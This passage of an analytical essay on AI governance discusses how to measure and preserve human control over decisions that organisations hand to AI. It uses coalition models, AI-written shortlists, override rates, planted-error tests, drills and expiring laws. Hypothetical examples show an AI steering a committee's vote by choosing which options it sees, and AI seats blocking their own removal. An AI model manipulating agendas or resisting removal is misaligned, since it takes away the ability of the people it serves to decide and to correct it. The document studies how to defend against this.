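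Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If each generation of models takes 120 days to develop, a 14-day wait would slow the company by about 10%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 33% to 43%. The real effect would be smaller because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait.

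Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Jedlička predicted that people would change AI development because of what they expected to happen. This delay comes closer to that than OpenAI's pauses do, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. But it is a delay of weeks at one company, and Diario TI adds that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

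Critics doubt both the measures and Amodei's standing to propose them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that AI companies have given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but objects to letting the head of the company that is winning the race set its pace. This raises the question of who speaks for society, because a slowdown that Anthropic designs may suit Anthropic, even if Amodei is sincere.

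Elected politicians have not agreed on whether to restrict AI either. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China. The US and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but does not restrict AI development.

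According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, the US government chose to cooperate with the companies rather than regulate them, and the vice president publicly praised this choice. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The same day, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

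The accord now has deadlines. Officials met the companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies promised to set minimum standards for their internal controls and to aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. If they keep these promises, outsiders will have a better chance of noticing when a model does something it shouldn't. But the accord doesn't give auditors the power to order a system to stop, which the court in The Hague had over SyRI.

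## How to measure human control and keep decisions reversible

Auditors who report on a company's AI have no standard test for how much say people keep once an organisation uses a model. AI companies already test whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure how much say people keep. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American research institute. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

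### Decisive coalitions on a committee of five

A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, and a decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive after losing any one member. Suppose five doctors allocate a hospital's beds by majority vote. Any four of them form a decisive coalition, but not a minimal one, because three are enough. There are ten minimal coalitions, one for each way of picking three of the five doctors.

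Moon and Boudreaux track the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and how many members are people and how many are AIs. They also describe three ways people lose influence: organisations remove them from decisions, organisations give AIs a vote, or AIs control which options reach the people who decide.

If the hospital removes two doctors and doesn't replace them, any two of the remaining three can decide. The number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three and their size from three to two, but all of them are still human. If the hospital instead gives seats to AIs, the number and size stay the same and only the composition changes:

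| Seats held by AIs | Coalitions with 3 people | With 2 people | With 1 person | With no people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each new AI takes one seat, but the effects are uneven. The first AI eliminates six of the ten all-human coalitions. Once a third AI joins, the AIs can decide without any doctor, and the doctors can no longer decide without an AI. A hospital that counted only seats could miss this threshold.

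The table treats the AIs as independent voters, which they may not be. If two seats run copies of the same model that always vote alike, and each doctor's vote is as unpredictable as a coin toss, the AIs lose only when all three doctors vote against them. They are therefore on the winning side in 87.5% of votes, compared with about 69% for each doctor on the original committee. The count of coalitions is the same whether or not the AIs are copies, so an auditor would also need to check how often they vote together.

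### When AI writes the shortlist

Now suppose all five seats belong to doctors again, and they must decide what share of beds to keep free for emergencies. The hospital currently keeps 10% free. The doctors would like 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. If they could propose any figure, 30% would win, because a majority would prefer it to any other figure.

But an AI draws up the shortlist and offers them only 10% or 49%. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) models an AI mediator whose proposals members vote on. In the model's simplest version, members back a proposal if it is closer to their ideal than what they have now. The doctor who wants 30% therefore votes for 49%, which is 19 points away from her ideal instead of 20. The doctors who want 40% and 50% join her, and the proposal passes by three votes to two. The AI could have got 15% or 30% adopted instead by offering that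 figure as the alternative to 10%. All ten minimal coalitions are still human, so the three metrics do not change.

The AI has this power because the current rule is far from what most doctors want. If the hospital already kept 30% of beds free, no proposal would beat it. A committee can therefore protect itself by fixing bad defaults early and letting any member add an option to the list.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because people never learn about the options the AI leaves out. A hospital could measure it by giving its committee of doctors the full list of options instead of the AI's shortlist in a random tenth of cases. If the doctors choose something missing from the shortlist in 30 of 100 such cases, the shortlist is probably changing the decision in about 30% of the other cases too. This works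 for a dozen options, but with 10,000, the hospital would have to compare shortlists from separate sources instead.

### Whether the end state describes AI control

The RAND report's summary says that the model has a formal end state, "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices". Moon and Boudreaux suggest that people monitor how far they are from this point. As a description of lost human control, however, the summary's wording fits some cases badly:

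| Who makes every decision | Minimal coalitions | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | 1 | Nothing |
| One human dictator | 1 | One person decides, and nobody else can |
| Five people who must all agree | 1 | Each person can block any change |
| Five AIs, by majority | 10 | Nothing |

The wording measures how concentrated power is but not who holds it. It therefore counts five people who must all agree as being in the end state, although none of them can be outvoted, and excludes five AIs that decide by majority, although people have lost all control. An auditor could tell these cases apart by also using the composition metric. Boudreaux evidently has composition in mind, since he says in the interview that AIs are in control in the end state.

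There is a better argument for including the human dictator. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a paper on how groups combine their members' beliefs, also treats anyone who alone forms a decisive coalition as a dictator. Moon and Boudreaux are concerned with people's ability to decide things together, and a society under a dictator has lost that ability whether the dictator is a person or a program.

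A rule that requires everyone to agree is different, partly because the members can abandon it. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2026) studies votes on whether to replace the voting rule itself, and calls a rule self-maintaining if no such vote would replace it. One of its results is that if voters do not know which side they will take on future questions, only a dictatorship is self-maintaining.

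Suppose each of the five people is equally likely to want or oppose any future change. If all five must agree, a member who opposes a change always gets her way, but one who wants it succeeds only one time in sixteen, so she gets her way about 53% of the time. Under majority rule the figure is 69%, so all five would vote to switch. A dictator already gets his way every time, so he would never vote to switch. An auditor could therefore ask whether the people subject to a rule have a way to end it. This test distinguishes a committee that needs everyone's agreement from a dictatorship better than counting coalitions does.

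A self-maintaining rule is permanent only as long as people follow the rules. Crowds and armies have removed many dictators without a vote, and people could switch off an AI that had the only vote if they still had access to its computers and could manage without it. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not be able to reverse the end state: the AIs would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be expensive and complicated. The count of coalitions can reveal only the first obstacle. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, it helps to estimate *H*, the influence people have now, but is of little use for estimating *Q*, the chance that they avoid losing it permanently.

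### Override rates and planted errors

Few organisations make their most important decisions by simple vote, so an auditor also needs measures that work in settings such as a hospital ward. Boudreaux proposes tracking how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Most hospitals could take these figures from their own records at little cost.

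Time per case is the easiest measure to interpret. A reviewer with 300 cases in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each, even if hospital policy requires careful review. The override rate is much more ambiguous. Suppose two hospitals each handle 1,000 cases and override the software 20 times. The staff at one may have caught all 20 of the software's errors, while the staff at the other caught only 20 of 100. Setting a target for overrides makes the rate even less useful, because staff can meet the target by changing decisions that don't matter.

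A hospital can test whether reviewers catch the software's errors by occasionally showing them a recommendation it knows to be wrong, recording whether they object, and canceling the recommendation before anyone acts on it. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. Because the errors are planted, the test works even when the software rarely makes mistakes of its own.

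Reviewers may learn to spot planted errors, especially if these are cruder than the software's real ones. A hospital also needs to plant many errors to measure the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 16 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so a lower result the next month may be due to chance. And a planted recommendation could hurt a patient if the hospital fails to cancel it.

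### What a minimum number of people protects

Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) support such a limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, arguing that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* adds that AI is democratically legitimate only if an identifiable human authority remains in charge of its decisions and people can contest them.

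On the committee of five, a rule that every minimal coalition must include a person would allow two AI seats but not three, because under majority rule three AIs could pass a decision alone. But this rule doesn't guarantee that people can act without the AIs. Suppose the committee has two AI seats and requires four votes out of five for any change. Every minimal coalition then includes at least two doctors, instead of at least one under majority rule, but the AIs can block their own removal even if all three doctors vote for it. A hospital that wants to keep its decisions reversible therefore needs a separate rule that people alone can take the AIs' seats away.

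Britain's liver transplant scheme would pass a test of minimum participation, because a named offer goes ahead only if the program makes it and the hospital accepts it. But the hospital can only accept or refuse what the program offers. A useful minimum would state what people must be able to do: propose an option, block one, or end the arrangement.

Bernardi and colleagues give examples of other powers that people could keep, without claiming that they would work. Auditors could check high-stakes AI decisions before anyone acts on them, and other experts could test the auditors by trying to trick them. Government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical posts, much as competition authorities intervene when companies harm consumers. Checking decisions in advance would take time, so it suits a decision about who runs a hospital's software better than one about which district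 loses power in the next two seconds.

### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires a minimum level of human participation in the use of AI that it classes as high-risk. This includes software that ranks emergency patients, assesses claims for public benefits or helps to keep electricity supplies safe. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject their output and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not apply to AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover many of the survival decisions that governments make.

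The duty for systems on the list was supposed to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved it to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Developers have more time to prepare, but hospitals and benefit offices also have longer to become dependent on software before the duty applies.

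Ben Green, who teaches at the University of Michigan's Ford School, doubts that requiring people to oversee algorithms works. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require such oversight of government algorithms and found that people are generally unable to do the job the policies give them, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate. Agencies and software suppliers can then avoid responsibility for harm, for example by blaming the official who approved a bad recommendation. Speaking about Google's spam filters, Green said that human reviewers have many cases and little time (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

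The charge of false legitimacy goes further than the evidence on automation bias, because a safeguard can do harm even if it catches some errors. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse benefits to 8 applicants in 100, and a program would wrongly refuse 15, so the ministry would never let it decide alone. The ministry buys the program only because an official will review every refusal. She catches three of the 15 errors, which improves the program's results but still leaves 12 applicants wrongly refused, four more than under the caseworkers.

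Green proposes making institutions, rather than individual reviewers, the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and give evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the algorithm could be adopted only with democratic approval. In the example, the ministry would have had to test the official's reviews beforehand, and would have found the difference between 12 wrong refusals and eight.

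### Replies to Green

People do sometimes catch an algorithm's errors. Green himself notes that staff who screen reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk program's mistaken recommendations. They could read the reports and the family's records as well as the program's score, so, like Petrov, they had other grounds for judging it. This suggests that requiring human oversight is more useful where reviewers have their own information, and may be nearly useless where they see only the program's output.

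The European law requires more than a person's presence. A hospital that gave its reviewer 96 seconds per case and no power to object would struggle to show that she had the required authority. But the law does not set the share of errors reviewers must catch, so a hospital could train its staff, give them a stop button and still not know whether they would press it at the right time. Regulators could close this gap by asking hospitals what share of planted errors their reviewers catch.

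Green's remedy can also fail. Australia's government started Robodebt despite a warning from its own lawyers, so an agency's own justification offers little protection unless someone outside the agency can reject it. This is why Green's requirement for democratic approval matters so much. Even then, few members of the public will read a technical report on bed allocation, and an approval given in 2027 may mean little by 2030 if the supplier has updated the software thirty times.

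The Dutch system SyRI, on the other hand, is evidence for Green's view. People investigated the addresses it flagged, but adding more investigators would not have removed the secrecy that the court objected to. Institutional review also happens before an agency depends on a program, when the program is easiest to refuse. That is a strong reason to do the review even if it works only some of the time. Agencies can still keep individual reviewers, who may notice a fault that appears later.

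### Reserve staff and drills

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations test whether they could return decisions to people, and maintain the expertise, institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating needed to do so. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how, without such measures, operators become passive supervisors who no longer know enough about a situation to step in.

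The obvious objection is cost. Suppose each of a region's 40 hospitals needs five people to allocate beds by hand around the clock, but now employs only one, to supervise the software. Keeping the other 160 on the payroll at £40,000 each would cost £6.4 million a year and cancel much of the saving. The region could instead train 160 nurses who have other jobs and have them practise two of their twenty working days each month. That would take a tenth of their time, worth £640,000 a year, or £16,000 for each hospital.

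The cheaper reserve is also weaker. If the software failed during an epidemic, hospitals would need the nurses in their own jobs. If all 40 hospitals used the same program, they would all need their reserves at once and could not lend staff to one another.

A hospital can run a drill in two ways. In a paper drill, staff allocate beds as if the software were off, but the hospital still follows the software. This puts no patient at risk, but the hospital doesn't learn whether its other systems would accept a human decision. In a live drill, the hospital follows the staff's decisions. If people make 30 wrong allocations in 1,000 and the software makes 10, a live drill that covers 500 patients a year causes about 10 extra errors. A hospital might accept those errors to stay able to cope without the software, but it should tell patients that it is doing so.

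Hospital managers can make a drill easy to pass by holding it on a quiet Sunday, announcing it a month ahead and giving the work to three senior nurses who remember allocating beds by hand before the software arrived. Such a drill would not show what the hospital could do after those nurses retired. A more realistic test would include staff who have only ever worked with the software. It would also cut off the supplier, because a hospital whose patient list exists only on the supplier's computers cannot allocate beds by hand, however skilled its nurses are. The hospital could then record how many hours it took people to take over, how many errors they made, what it cost and how long they could have kept going.

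Leaving some decisions with people permanently may be simpler than running drills, and it let British transplant centres take back the liver decisions in 2020. A hospital could let doctors allocate a random tenth of its beds, which would keep them in practice and let the hospital compare their results with the software's all year. However, some patients will get the worse method whenever the two differ, and managers will want to end the arrangement as soon as the software clearly does better.

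### Laws that expire

Drills help people stay able to take decisions back, but somebody still has to choose to do so. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless people vote to renew them. He thinks this is most useful where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with the rights of AI systems or the governance of a project to build AGI, but he presents it as an idea that needs more research.

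If a law that delegates decisions to software has an expiry date, its supporters have to win a vote to keep it, instead of its opponents having to win one to repeal it. For example, if a parliament is deadlocked over a permanent law that lets software allocate hospital beds, the software keeps allocating them, but if the law expires during the deadlock, the decision returns to doctors.

MacAskill cites Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Madison replied in 1790 that a government that ended on a set date could leave the country without one for a time, and that frequent revision would encourage factions and weaken public respect for government. His concern about a gap applies even more strongly to software that runs a hospital or a power grid. If the law authorizing the software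 expires and no one can do the work without it, parliament has to renew the law whatever it thinks of the results. An expiry date preserves a real choice only if people have practised doing the work themselves, so a legislature could require a successful live drill without the software in the year before each renewal vote.

Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, is MacAskill's example of success. Its members began with interim agreements in 1964. They started negotiating permanent ones in 1969, and these came into force in 1973. The promise of renegotiation helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. The example also shows that a temporary arrangement can last nearly a decade and that its replacement may be permanent.

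Renewing powers that have an expiry date can become routine. The Patriot Act of 2001 set several surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but the US Congress repeatedly extended some of them until they lapsed in 2020. The expiry dates forced Congress to keep debating the powers, and in 2015 it restricted one of them after a public outcry. But for most of that time, agencies kept the powers because legislators did not want to be blamed for letting them end.

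Twenty years may also be too long if AI speeds up change. MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. Suppose a law expires once the world has done 20 times as much computation as in the law's first year, and yearly computation doubles every year. The law would expire a few months into its fifth year, so legislators could reconsider it sooner when AI was growing quickly. But someone would have to measure the world's computation, and companies could hide some of theirs to delay the law's expiry.

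Expiry dates can protect or weaken human control, depending on which laws have them. Under a 20-year expiry rule, a law that reserves nuclear launch decisions for people would also need renewal every 20 years, and a single failed vote could end it. Legislators who want to keep decisions reversible would do better to put expiry dates on laws that hand decisions to software, but not on laws that guarantee people the power to take those decisions back.
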